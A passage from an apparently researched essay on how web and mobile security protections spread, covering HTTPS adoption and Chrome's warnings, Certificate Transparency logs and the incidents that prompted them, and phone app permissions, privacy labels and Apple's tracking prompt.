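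**Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority whose founders included people from Mozilla and the EFF, began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015. It had more than 20 million in use by January 2017. jefftk's experience is a small piece of evidence for its effect, since his own sites had gone without HTTPS mainly because certificates were a bother. Mirian, Savage and Voelker (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, studied a million sites and found that HTTPS use was correlated with cost and the choice of hosting company, but not clearly with a site's age or software. These correlations fit the view that small sites adopted HTTPS when it became cheap or when their host set it up for them. Cost explains much less about Facebook, which could always afford a certificate.

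Google began favouring HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014. Felt, Barnes and colleagues quote Google calling this "a very lightweight signal" and say that it encourages adoption "in theory". Kerschbaumer and colleagues write that it "presumably" helped. Neither group measured its effect on adoption. Even measuring rankings would not show whether it helped, because site owners might have switched to HTTPS believing it would bring more visitors, whether or not it did.

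**Features reserved for HTTPS.** Browser makers stopped letting unencrypted pages use some features. That November, Google's Chromium Blog (2016) listed offline use, notifications, access to the visitor's location and autofill for card details. Sites that relied on any of these needed HTTPS to work properly. Felt, Barnes and colleagues attribute part of the growth in HTTPS among top sites to the desire for such features, but again don't measure the effect.

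**Warnings** are the only measure by browser makers with a published before-and-after figure. *Next steps toward more connection security* (Schechter, 2017) reports that in the three months after the first "Not secure" labels, the share of desktop page visits that went to unencrypted pages with password or card forms fell by 23 per cent. Some of that fall would have happened without the label, because HTTPS was already spreading. On Macs, the unencrypted share of Chrome's traffic fell from 40 to about 25 per cent in the year to October 2017, which at a steady pace is a relative fall of about 11 per cent every three months. The label might therefore account for roughly half of the 23 per cent. The true share could be higher, because the label also contributed to the yearly trend, or lower, because password pages were probably moving to HTTPS faster than the rest.

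The warnings also came too late to have started the growth. More than half of desktop page loads in Chrome used HTTPS by November 2016, before Chrome had labelled any page "Not secure". Of 100 leading sites outside Google, 24 used HTTPS by default in February 2016 and 44 a year later, just days after the first labels appeared. Some site owners may have switched early because Google announced its plan in September 2016, but the announcement can't explain the growth that spring.

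In October 2016, only 31 per cent of Chrome page loads on Windows in Japan used HTTPS, against 59 per cent in the United States, although the same browsers and free certificates were available in both countries. A year later Japan had reached 55 per cent. Schechter links the increase to large sites such as Rakuten and Yahoo Japan, which made much of their switch to HTTPS that year. Worldwide pressures may have pushed those companies to switch, but Japan's figure did not rise much until they did.

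No authority can issue a trusted certificate for a local address such as 192.168.0.1, because millions of home routers use that same address. Chrome labels pages at local addresses "Not secure" too, yet they remain the largest source of unencrypted page loads. The comparison with public websites is imperfect, since a router's settings page has no customers to lose and is harder to attack from outside. Still, warnings alone evidently achieve little when the owner has no easy way to adopt HTTPS.

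Researchers have measured little about what caused HTTPS to spread. Google could have labelled a random half of unencrypted sites first and compared them with the rest, although the owners of the labelled sites could fairly have objected. Without such an experiment, the best reading is that large sites produced the early growth in encrypted page loads, cheap certificates brought in small sites, and the warnings sped up adoption among the remaining sites. Each step also made the next one easier. Google could not reasonably have put public pressure on small sites while certificates cost money, and it could not have warned about every unencrypted page while half the web was unencrypted.

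### How many people asked for it

Felt, Barnes and colleagues also attribute the growth among top sites partly to "growing public demand for HTTPS". They offer no evidence for this, and the evidence on what users did suggests otherwise.

In 2010, the EFF and the Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use, released HTTPS Everywhere, an add-on that switched people to the encrypted version of a site when one existed. jefftk recalls that most people never installed it, and doesn't think he did either.

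Mozilla later built a stricter version of the idea into Firefox as HTTPS-Only Mode, which tries to encrypt every connection and warns users when it can't. Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla report that only about two million people have ever turned it on, and that about a third of them turned it off again. Their study drew on data from more than 140 million Firefox users in one month. Two million is about 1.4 per cent of that, though the two figures cover different periods and not quite the same people.

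As with any opt-in feature, the two million users are only a minimum measure of demand. The third who switched it off are more informative, because they had wanted the protection enough to find the setting and then decided it was not worth the interruptions. They may have judged that the sites they wanted to read, such as an old recipe site, were harmless, though researchers might call their behavior an example of the privacy paradox.

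Kerschbaumer and colleagues conclude that people care about security but care slightly more about browsing without interruption, and that protection therefore has to be built in. Their figures support this. HTTPS-First, a milder mode that tries encryption and falls back to HTTP without a warning if it fails, was already on for addresses people typed in. It accounted for 30 per cent of the page loads that Firefox or the website upgraded to HTTPS, compared with 2 per cent for HTTPS-Only Mode.

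Chrome's Enhanced Protection, a setting that checks more thoroughly for dangerous sites, is an apparent counterexample because more than a billion people have opted in to it. This shows that an optional security feature can become popular when a company with Google's reach promotes it. But these people chose a setting that promised more safety in general, and it did not include warnings about unencrypted pages until 2026.

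By the attribution test, expert advocates came first, some of them working inside the browser companies. Website owners could refuse to adopt HTTPS, but browser makers put steadily more pressure on those who did. Governments played a small part. The White House required HTTPS for federal websites, but nobody imposed a similar rule on the web as a whole. Users mattered in one respect, because an owner who felt sure that visitors would not care about the "Not secure" label could have left it there. By showing the label, browser makers turned a vague unease that few users would have acted on by themselves into something that owners thought could cost them money.

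### Chrome's warning by default

The "Not secure" label appears after the page has loaded, a weakness that rewording it cannot fix. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that by then an attacker may already have seen the user's data or tampered with the page. Some unencrypted connections never show a label. A link may lead to an unencrypted address that redirects the visitor to an encrypted one within a fraction of a second, which is enough time for an attacker to send them somewhere else.

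Since 2022 Chrome had offered an optional setting that asked for permission before opening an unencrypted page. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues announced that Google would turn it on for everyone a year later, with version 154. In a trial, the typical user had seen fewer than one warning a week. Google had also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits, and found that many of them could switch to HTTPS without much trouble but had never got round to it.

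The change shipped on schedule. 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026), a Japanese news report, says Chrome 154 was released on 22 September 2026 with the warning on by default. On 21 October, DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that the warning now covered all users.

Chrome warns users and asks permission before their first visit to an unencrypted site, and does not ask again unless they go two weeks without returning. The warning does not appear for local addresses, and users can switch it off. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that, according to Google's early figures, nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 per cent see three or more. Google says that Chrome is the first browser to show these warnings to everyone by default.

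Chrome's new warning is almost the same as the Firefox feature that a third of its users turned off. The difference is partly that Chrome leaves out local addresses and keeps track of which sites people have visited, and partly that so few sites still lack HTTPS. Google has not said how many people click through the warning, so it is too early to tell how much it protects them. It may do more by pressing the owners of the remaining sites to switch to HTTPS.

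Browser makers can use the same kind of threat against certificate authorities. In December 2026 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority using a particular type of signing key. The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners who do nothing will lose visitors, though hardly any of those visitors could name the technical detail behind the warning. Browser makers had already used this kind of threat to make authorities publicly log the certificates they issue.

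## Public logs of website certificates

The demand for public logs grew out of a 2011 attack on people in Iran. In June, someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and in July used its systems to issue a certificate for google.com. Google was not a DigiNotar customer, but browsers accept a certificate for any website from any authority they trust. Whoever held the certificate could pose as Google, and most browsers would show no warning.

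DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google. By the end of the month it believed the trouble was over. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered the Google certificate, 95 per cent of them in Iran. SiliconANGLE's *Fraudulent Google Certificate Put Iranian Users At Risk for Two Months* (2011) credits an Iranian user with uncovering the attack in late August. That user had seen a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used. Few other websites had this protection.

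The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more, because the intruder had controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records and had altered those records. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system that records certificates in public logs outside the issuing authority's control.

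### From certificate to public record

A shop that wants a certificate today sets off the following steps, usually without knowing it.

1. The certificate authority sends a nearly finished copy of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to publish it, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises inside the certificate, which the shop installs as usual.
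4. When a customer visits, the browser checks the signatures on the promises against its list of recognised logs. It refuses to connect if there are too few valid ones.
5. Anyone can search the logs. If the shop's owner finds a certificate they never requested, they can ask the authority to revoke it, and browser makers can stop trusting an authority that misbehaves.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two organisations must run those logs. Under this policy, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to publish the false certificate where Google could find it, or Chrome would have rejected it.

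This is only useful if a log's operator can't delete an embarrassing entry later. Logs prevent that with a hash tree. A hash function turns any file into a short number, its fingerprint, and the tree combines fingerprints in pairs until one number is left at the top. Real fingerprints have up to 78 digits, but this simplified example uses two-digit ones. It combines each pair by multiplying the left number by 7 and the right number by 3, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits.

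| State of the log | Certificates' fingerprints | After combining pairs | Top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four certificates | 12, 45, 30, 25 | 19, 85 | 88 |
| The log deletes 45 | 12, 30, 25 | 74, 25 | 93 |
| The log keeps all four and adds two | 12, 45, 30, 25, 51, 18 | 19, 85, 11, then 88, 11 | 49 |

The log's operator signs each top number and publishes it. If the operator deletes the certificate with fingerprint 45, the top number becomes 93, and anyone who saved the signed 88 can prove that the operator changed the log's history. If the operator has only added certificates, it can prove this by supplying 11. Combining 88 with 11 gives the new top number, 49, which shows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. To prove that the log contains certificate 45, the operator needs to supply only 12 and 85, from which anyone can recompute 88. For a log with a billion certificates,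 such a proof takes about 30 fingerprints.

With two-digit numbers, a dishonest log operator could adjust another entry until the top number came back to 88, but nobody knows how to do this with real fingerprints. An operator could still keep two trees and show them to different people, so outsiders need to compare the top numbers they receive. In February 2017, after an Amazon outage, a log run by the company Venafi published two versions that contradicted each other. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the contradiction, and Chrome disqualified the log.

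Browsers do little of this checking when they load a page. Keeler, an engineer at Mozilla, wrote in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025) that a browser can skip "the complicated Merkle tree stuff" and just verify the signed promises. An attacker who stole the signing keys of logs run by two organisations could therefore fool the browser until somebody checked those logs and found the certificate missing.

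### How Chrome made logging compulsory

Google announced its first requirement in September 2013, for the Extended Validation certificates that put a company's name in the address bar. From January 2015, Chrome displayed the name only if the certificate came with enough promises from log operators or was already on a list of logged certificates. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues found in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (2019) that most authorities waited until the last month before the deadline to include these promises in the certificates.

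The penalty was mild, because an unlogged certificate still worked. But that September Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it as a test. In its first report, Symantec admitted to 23 such certificates. Google searched the logs for a few minutes and found several more, and Symantec then disclosed another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

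Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. This time Chrome blocked pages that failed the check. Several popular websites had problems because they had accidentally chosen a Symantec option that removed their full names from the logs. Even so, logging failures made up 1.2 per cent of Chrome's certificate errors in one week of early September, and 0.3 per cent a month later.

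The general rule applies to every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Google had planned it for October 2017, but *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) announced a six-month delay, partly to give other browser makers time to work on compatible rules. Certificate authorities can still issue unlogged certificates without breaking Chrome's rules for them, but Chrome won't accept those certificates, and few customers would pay for one that causes an error for most of their visitors.

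The logs also expose names that website owners would rather keep private. A certificate for an internal address can reveal the name of an unannounced product or a company's partner. Some organisations asked for a way to hide such names, but Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that this would also let attackers and dishonest authorities hide false certificates. To keep these names private, owners can instead get one certificate that covers every address under a domain, or run a private authority that only their own machines trust.

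### What users did with the errors

In the week ending 1 February 2018, before the general rule took effect, 63.2 per cent of Chrome's HTTPS connections met its logging policy, although Chrome required this of only 15 per cent. Stark and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a few companies. Of the sites that complied among the 10,000 most popular, 42 per cent had certificates obtained by Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many other companies, and 27 per cent had certificates issued by Symantec's certificate authorities. The owners of those sites mostly did not have to do anything.

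Few people saw a logging error even after the general rule began. In the week ending 2 September 2018, 99.5 per cent of the connections that had to comply did so. But people who saw logging errors clicked through 49.0 per cent of them, compared with 28.2 per cent of all certificate errors that Chrome lets people bypass.

That doesn't show they objected to public logs. Chrome's error pages look nearly identical whatever is wrong with a certificate, and most of these users were probably on genuine websites. None of the ten sites causing the most errors that week had any logging promises, and eight of them belonged to governments, so someone trying to pay a tax bill had good reason to continue.

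Stark and colleagues also read 75 threads about the error on Chrome's help forum. In 19 per cent, users noted that the sites worked in another browser or said they would use one. One wrote, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like." Many of the threads date from a 2016 bug that made outdated copies of Chrome show false errors, and people who post on a help forum are not typical users. Still, the threads illustrate how a browser that enforces a protection alone can lose users to one that doesn't, because users see only that the second browser opens the page.

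### Dependence on a few companies

Stark and colleagues give three reasons for the low error rate. A small number of certificate authorities could handle compliance for millions of websites, Chrome could find problems by introducing the rule in stages, and browser makers could soften the consequences when a log failed. An earlier protection against false certificates, in which each website told browsers which keys to expect, had depended on site owners to set it up correctly. Hardly any owners did, and Chrome abandoned the protection.

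The researchers also warn that logging might not have spread without large investments by Google and Cloudflare. Nearly all the researchers worked for one of those companies, so they had reason to emphasise their employers' role. Still, the behaviour of the authorities before the 2015 deadline supports their claim, and users had no part in the decision.

Other browser makers took longer. Apple announced that it would require logging for certificates issued after October 2018, and Safari now does. Microsoft's Edge also requires it. Firefox did not require logging on computers until version 135 in February 2025, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox on Android phones has required it since version 145. Mozilla had struggled with an implementation that slowed the browser down, and some of its developers doubted that the protection was worth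 the effort. Keeler accepted much of that criticism, including that the system gives "relatively weak security properties" for its complexity, but still thought it useful.

For almost seven years, a forged and unlogged certificate that Chrome rejected could have worked in Firefox. There is no sign that Mozilla lost users over this. Firefox users still got some indirect protection, because certificate authorities logged certificates to satisfy Chrome, and website owners could search those logs whichever browser their visitors used.

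Firefox still takes its list of recognised logs from Google's. Android does too, according to DeBlasio, a manager on Chrome's network-security team. In a 2025 talk, DeBlasio described how apps from McDonald's, UPS and several banks had started crashing for tens of millions of people. DeBlasio stressed that Google does not intend other software to simply copy Chrome's list. agwa.name's *cas are issuing broken certificates again* describes how someone at Chrome mistakenly set a 70-day waiting period for new logs instead of the usual 30, which delayed the date when certificate authorities could safely rely on them.

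Google (2026) plans to build logging into the certificate itself. It is developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which replace much of the usual chain of signatures with a short proof that the certificate is in a published hash tree. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects them to be in use by about the end of 2027.

### Who reads the logs

The logs are too long for anyone to read in full. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a public search service, counts 127.4 billion entries. Website owners can use software to check the logs for their own domain names, while researchers and browser makers look for authorities that break the rules. In late 2025, the researcher Andrew Ayer (2025) named ten authorities whose new certificates relied on logs that some browsers did not yet recognise. Those authorities could then fix the problem before many visitors to their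 customers' websites saw an error.

In September 2026 attackers took control of the internet domain registries for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. This let them pass the usual checks of who controls a website and obtain certificates for names such as google.com.gh. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found 12 false certificates for Google and YouTube by searching public logs. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports a wider count of 32, which journalists at iTnews reached by comparing the logs with Chrome's blocklist.

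The logs did not stop the attack, and the response was not especially fast. Authorities revoked the 12 certificates between 34 hours and more than six and a half days after they first appeared in a log, although Chrome may have blocked them sooner. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), published on 6 October, says the company became aware of the hijacks "last week", although the first certificates had been public since 22 September. If Google can take that long to notice false certificates in its own name, a small shop without monitoring software may never notice them. But once Google knew of the hijacks, it could search the logs for other victims and block their false certificates too, which nobody could do reliably with DigiNotar's altered records.

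The absence of certificates from the logs can also be informative. In October 2026, a researcher reported that eight secret keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were tiny numbers. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight in under a second, and one was the number 4. Since April 2025, anyone could have used six of these keys to forge certificates for any website. No website certificate from those keys had appeared in the logs, so any forgery would have been unlogged and Chrome would have rejected it by default.

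Helme points out that this reassures only people using browsers. Many other programs that connect over HTTPS, including tools that download and install software, never check for logging promises. A forger who targeted those programs had no need to log a forged certificate, so the logs can't show whether anyone targeted them. No gatekeeper had required logging for those programs. Chrome itself stops enforcing the rule if it goes 70 days without an update.

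### Logs for message keys and AI servers

Messaging companies have adapted the design to detect a server that swaps people's keys. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben could catch the server only by comparing safety codes. With a key log, the server must also record each person's public number. If it gives Ana a 16 instead of Ben's 19, either the log also shows 16, and Ben's phone could detect a number it never created, or Ana's number doesn't match the log.

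WhatsApp introduced such a log in 2023, and Apple added one for iMessage the same year. WhatsApp's app checks a contact's key when the user opens that contact's encryption screen. Apple's check runs in the background, but like other opt-in features, it doesn't protect people who never turn it on, in this case through the Contact Key Verification setting. Neither company lets the public browse its log the way they can browse website certificates, since that could reveal who uses the service. Cloudflare checks that WhatsApp only adds to its log, but users' own phones have to detect false keys.

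Apple went further in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It records the fingerprint of every version of the servers' software in a public log and releases the software for researchers to examine. Before sending a request, the phone verifies which version the server is running and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. Apple also released tools for running the software on a Mac and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

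No mass petition preceded this, but Apple had long advertised that iPhones keep personal data on the device, and it probably needed a convincing explanation for sending some of it elsewhere. The proof still depends on hardware that Apple designed, and Apple published readable source code for only some of the components. Even so, researchers do not have to negotiate access before they start, as outside examiners of AI models usually do. They can check whether the servers' code keeps a copy of someone's request, although they cannot tell from the software images why the model gave a particular answer.

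## App permissions, privacy dashboards and privacy labels

Few iPhone owners will look at Apple's log of server software, but nearly all have answered a prompt asking whether an app may use their location, contacts or microphone. Phones now show people information about their apps in five main ways.

| Form | When it appeared | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| List of permissions at installation | Android, 2008 | The system blocks anything not on the list |
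| Prompt at first use | iPhone location, 2008; iPhone contacts, 2012; Android, 2015 | The system blocks access until the user agrees |
| Live sign that the camera or microphone is on | iPhone, 2020; Android, 2021 | The system detects the use itself |
| Dashboard of past access | Android and iPhone, 2021 | The system keeps the record |
| Privacy label in the app store | Apple, 2020; Google, 2022 | The developer's word |

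The operating system can back the first four because it controls each app's access to the phone's data. A map app has to request the phone's location from the system, which checks the owner's answer and either supplies the location or refuses. At the same time, the system can show an indicator and add a log entry. Once it hands over the data, it no longer controls how the data is used. It can't tell whether a developer uses someone's contacts to find their friends or sells the contacts, and it can't verify the short reason the developer writes for the prompt.

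Some apps also get around permission checks. Reardon and colleagues tested more than 88,000 Android apps for *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019) and found some that obtained data without the matching permission, for example by reading the location stored in photos.

### Path and the address-book prompt

In February 2012, *Path uploads your entire iPhone address book to its servers* (Thampi, 2012) revealed that Path, a social network for close friends, was copying users' contacts. Arun Thampi, a developer in Singapore, had found his own address book, including names, email addresses and phone numbers, in the data the app sent. He didn't remember agreeing to this, so he started again with a new account and got the same result. Path's chief executive, Dave Morin, replied under the post that the company used the contacts to help people find their friends. Path soon released a version that asked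 users before uploading their contacts.

Apple's software had made the upload possible, because iPhone apps needed permission to read the owner's location but not their contacts. Another developer, Michael Tsai, had complained about this in 2010 (*Path Uploads Your Entire iPhone Address Book to Its Servers*, 2012). He couldn't see why location got so much protection when any app could upload his address book, photos and clipboard, which apps could still do two years later.

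On 15 February 2012 two members of Congress, G. K. Butterfield and Henry Waxman, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. They asked why iPhone owners could turn off location sharing in one place but had no such control over their address books, and gave Apple two weeks to answer (The Next Web, 2012). Apple told the press the same day that apps taking contacts without permission already broke its rules, and that a future software release would require them to ask first. The September release added permission prompts for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos.

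Path backed down within days, but only Apple could change the rule for every app. Apple's quick reply suggests that it had decided to add the prompt before the letter arrived, perhaps because of a week of bad headlines. The letter may only have brought the announcement forward. Ordinary users had little leverage, since an angry iPhone owner would have had to buy a different phone, and Android asked about contacts only in the list of permissions it showed at installation.

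Tsai had named the clipboard in the same complaint, but it caused no scandal. No politician wrote to Apple about it, and apps could read it silently for another eight years. In early 2020 the researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk showed that dozens of popular apps did so. Apple's next major release displayed a notice whenever an app read text copied from another app. People testing an early version saw the notice appear repeatedly as they typed in TikTok, which blamed an anti-spam feature and promised to remove it.

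Regulators also responded to apps' handling of data, but at first they mostly obtained privacy policies. A week after the letter from Congress, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, announced an agreement with Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry. Their app stores would give developers a place to link to a privacy policy, so that people could read it before downloading, and give users a way to report apps that broke the rules. The agreement applied a state law in force since 2004. Developers can add a privacy policy easily, but the surveys of website users found that such policies are hard to read.

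In February 2013 the FTC fined Path $800,000, mainly for collecting children's information without their parents' consent. On the same day, FTC staff recommended that phone operating systems include prompts before apps took sensitive data, a dashboard for reviewing apps' access, icons showing when data was leaving the phone, and a way to refuse tracking across apps. The recommendations weren't binding, but phones had some version of each feature within about eight years.

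### Android's move from a list to a prompt

Adrienne Porter Felt, who later worked on Chrome's "Not secure" label, led the Berkeley research behind the 17 per cent figure. For *Android Permissions* (2012), she and her colleagues watched 25 people use their phones and surveyed another 308 online. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions list that Android showed at installation. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

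Reading the list would not have helped users much anyway, because they had to accept every permission or give up the app. In July 2013 enthusiasts discovered a hidden screen called App Ops in the latest version of Android. It let them withdraw a single permission, such as a torch app's access to location, while keeping the app. The EFF praised the screen that December, then found that Google had removed it in an update released the same week. Google told the EFF that it had released App Ops by accident and that using it could break apps.

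The EFF doubted this explanation, but the technical problem was real. Developers had assumed that an installed app had every permission it listed, and some apps would have crashed if one was missing. Still, Google could have fixed the screen instead of removing it. Only the few people who had gone looking for the screen lost it, so Google risked little by removing it.

Android 6, released in October 2015, asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them and let users withdraw them later. The change spread slowly, and a year later fewer than a quarter of Android devices ran that version or a newer one. Developers could also avoid the prompts by building their apps for an older version of Android, until Google's store stopped accepting such apps and updates in 2018.

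Prompts let people refuse apps' requests for data, but people refused less often than surveys might suggest. Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps behaved on 36 people's phones for a week and then asked the owners about particular requests (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). At least 80 per cent of the owners would have blocked something, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests. In 2017, Bonné and colleagues followed 157 people using the new prompts, and those people refused about 16 per cent of requests.

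Part of the gap comes from what each study measured. Wijesekera's participants judged requests that apps made at any time, including while the phone was in a pocket. A prompt typically appears just after someone presses a button, when agreeing is the easiest way to continue. A person may let a messaging app use the microphone to record a greeting without thinking about how else the app could use the microphone later.

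The reasons developers give in prompts are poor evidence too. Tan and colleagues (2014) found that iPhone users were more likely to grant permission when a prompt included an explanation, but the explanation's content made no significant difference.

Google had several reasons to replace the list. Felt's research had shown that it failed, the FTC's staff had recommended prompts, and the iPhone had offered them for contacts since 2012. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most. Losing customers probably mattered least, because Android's share of new smartphones rose above 80 per cent while the old list was still in place. Google had the power to refuse finer controls and did so for years, although App Ops shows that its engineers could build them well before the company was willing to offer them.

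### Recording signs and dashboards

In September 2020, Apple added an orange dot that appears when an app uses the microphone and a green one for the camera. Android followed with similar indicators in October 2021, along with a dashboard showing which apps had used the location, camera or microphone in the past 24 hours. Two months later, Apple released its App Privacy Report, which covers seven days and also lists the internet addresses that apps contact. It records nothing until the user turns it on.

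Many people probably miss the dots. Portnoff and colleagues (2015) tested the light beside a laptop's camera and found that 45 per cent of participants noticed it while working on the computer, but only 5 per cent noticed it while doing a paper task in front of the computer. But an indicator can protect people who never look at it if others notice it, as the clipboard notice did when a few testers caught TikTok reading the clipboard.

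A privacy dashboard can only help people who open it. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi and colleagues gave 23 people an App Ops-style screen for changing permissions, and later sent them daily messages about how often apps had collected their data. After receiving the messages, 95 per cent of participants reviewed their permissions and 58 per cent restricted some of them further, though they could already have done both without the messages. The group was tiny, but the result supports Zimmermann's distinction between tools that notify people and tools they must seek out.

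Seeing the data a company has collected about them can make people less concerned about the collection. Farke and colleagues (2021) had 153 people look through My Activity, a Google dashboard of their searches and other online activity. The amount of detail surprised them, yet afterwards they were less concerned and saw more benefit in the collection. Only a quarter said they would change a setting or their behaviour. Perhaps they had vaguely suspected something worse, and the record turned out to be familiar and mostly dull. If this effect is common, a company that profits from the data may be glad to offer a dashboard.

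No mass protest preceded the dots or dashboards. Google and Apple announced their dashboards within three weeks of each other in 2021, too close together for either to have simply copied the other, though each could have expected its rival to act. The FTC's staff had suggested the idea eight years earlier, and academics had been testing versions of it. Both companies were also advertising their concern for privacy by then, so a wish to appeal to customers may have influenced them. The dots are always on, so users couldn't express a preference about them, and neither company seems to have published how many people open its dashboard. The evidence therefore suggests that the features came from competition between two gatekeepers, using ideas from experts and officials.

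### Labels that nobody checks

In 2009 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a privacy label modelled on the nutrition table on packaged food. Apple began requiring similar labels from app developers in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. The labels list the kinds of data an app collects and what the developer does with them. Apple's labels carry a notice that Apple has not verified the information, whereas a laboratory can test the sugar content stated on a packet of biscuits and a food regulator can punish the maker if it is wrong.

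Outsiders soon found that many of the labels were wrong.

| Who checked | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Fowler, *Washington Post*, 2021 | About two dozen iPhone apps | More than a dozen labels were misleading or false |
| Kollnig and colleagues, 2022 | iPhone apps whose labels declared no data collection | 80 per cent contained tracking software |
| Mozilla, 2023 | 40 popular Android apps' labels and privacy policies | Nearly 80 per cent had discrepancies |
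| Arkalakis and colleagues, 2024 | The behaviour of almost 5,000 Android apps | 81 per cent misrepresented what they collected or shared |

These four figures measure different things. An app can contain tracking software without using it, so Kollnig's figure may count some accurate labels as false. Mozilla compared one statement by the developer with another, so it would have missed a false claim that appeared in both. The 81 per cent found by Arkalakis and colleagues is the strongest evidence, because they ran the apps and recorded the data sent, but their figure counts an app that left one item off its label the same as an app that left off everything.

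Developers also make honest mistakes. Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels and found that they misunderstood Apple's terms and overlooked data collected by third-party code in their apps. Third-party code also caused most of the omissions in the 2024 audit, although the app's own code was responsible in 41 per cent of cases. Google's definitions add to the confusion because they do not count some transfers as sharing, such as those to a company that processes data on the developer's behalf.

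Whatever the cause, the result resembles the market for lemons. A developer who collects no data gains little from a label saying so if shoppers have learned that such labels are often false. Apple and Google could run automated tests like those in the audits and reject apps whose traffic contradicts their labels. That would cost money and delay some apps, and few shoppers could tell which store was checking.

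### How App Tracking Transparency works

Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule combines a control that the iPhone enforces with a promise from the developer. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that apps from different companies can use to recognise the same phone. If a shoe shop's app and a newspaper's app both send it to an advertising firm, the firm can show boots in the newspaper's app to someone who looked at them in the shop's. Since April 2021, iPhones have withheld this number from each app unless the user allows tracking when the app asks.

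Apple bans identifying phones by other means, such as matching scrambled email addresses or "fingerprinting" a phone from its settings and connection. The iPhone can't fully enforce this ban because developers can do the identifying on their servers, where the phone can't detect it. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that shared an identifier which a server calculated from such details. Companies may also combine data from their own apps. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, notes that Facebook can link data from its various apps through a user's Facebook account without showing the prompt.

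Nobody agrees on how many people accept tracking. Most of the figures in this table come from the French case.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who accept Apple's prompt, from publishers, 2022 | 35–47% |
| Users who accept Apple's prompt, from Apple | 50–60% |
| Users who accept publishers' own consent windows | 65–83% |
| Users who accept Apple's separate prompt for its own advertising, from Apple | About 20% |
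| Advertising requests from the *Daily Mail* with an identifier, October 2022 | 27% |

The publishers' range excludes the magazine group CMI, whose three press apps averaged 14 per cent. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives 11 to 15 per cent for the period after the launch, and cites the measurement company Adjust for an industry average of 38 per cent in early 2026.

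Some of the disagreement may come from who is counted, since the same group of people can produce different opt-in rates. Suppose 30 of 100 iPhone owners have set their phones to refuse all tracking requests, so they never see a prompt. If 35 of the other 70 agree to tracking, the rate is 50 per cent of those asked but 35 per cent of all owners. If 28 of those 35 also accept the publisher's own consent window, the advertising identifier is available for 28 per cent of all owners.

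The effect on advertising is clearer. The advertising company Criteo told the French authority that the number of ads it placed fell by 61 per cent on iPhones between February and August 2021 and rose by 5 per cent on Android. Another firm, Adikteev, reported that its sales fell by 67 per cent on iPhones and grew by 47 per cent on Android. Both companies had an interest in stressing their losses, and the money that moved from iPhones to Android exaggerates the contrast. But Android, which did not have the rule, is the obvious comparison, and the two firms' advertising there did not fall. Meta expected to lose $10 billion of revenue in a year, according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, a report for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

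A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, described by PPC Land, compared Apple's store with Google's and found that the rule made an app only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, or about one app in 1,400. A larger shift from advertising to paid apps would have suited Apple, which often takes a commission on payments but generally gets no share of apps' advertising revenue.

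### Why Apple imposed the tracking rule

Privacy groups had criticised tracking in apps for years before Apple announced in June 2020 that apps would have to ask users for permission to track them. No law required this prompt, and advertisers objected loudly, so Apple could easily have ignored the criticism. Google kept Android's advertising identifier available unless the user opted out, even though its customers had read the same news about tracking. The obvious difference is that Google earns most of its money from advertising, while Apple could use the rule to sell phones and stood to lose much less.

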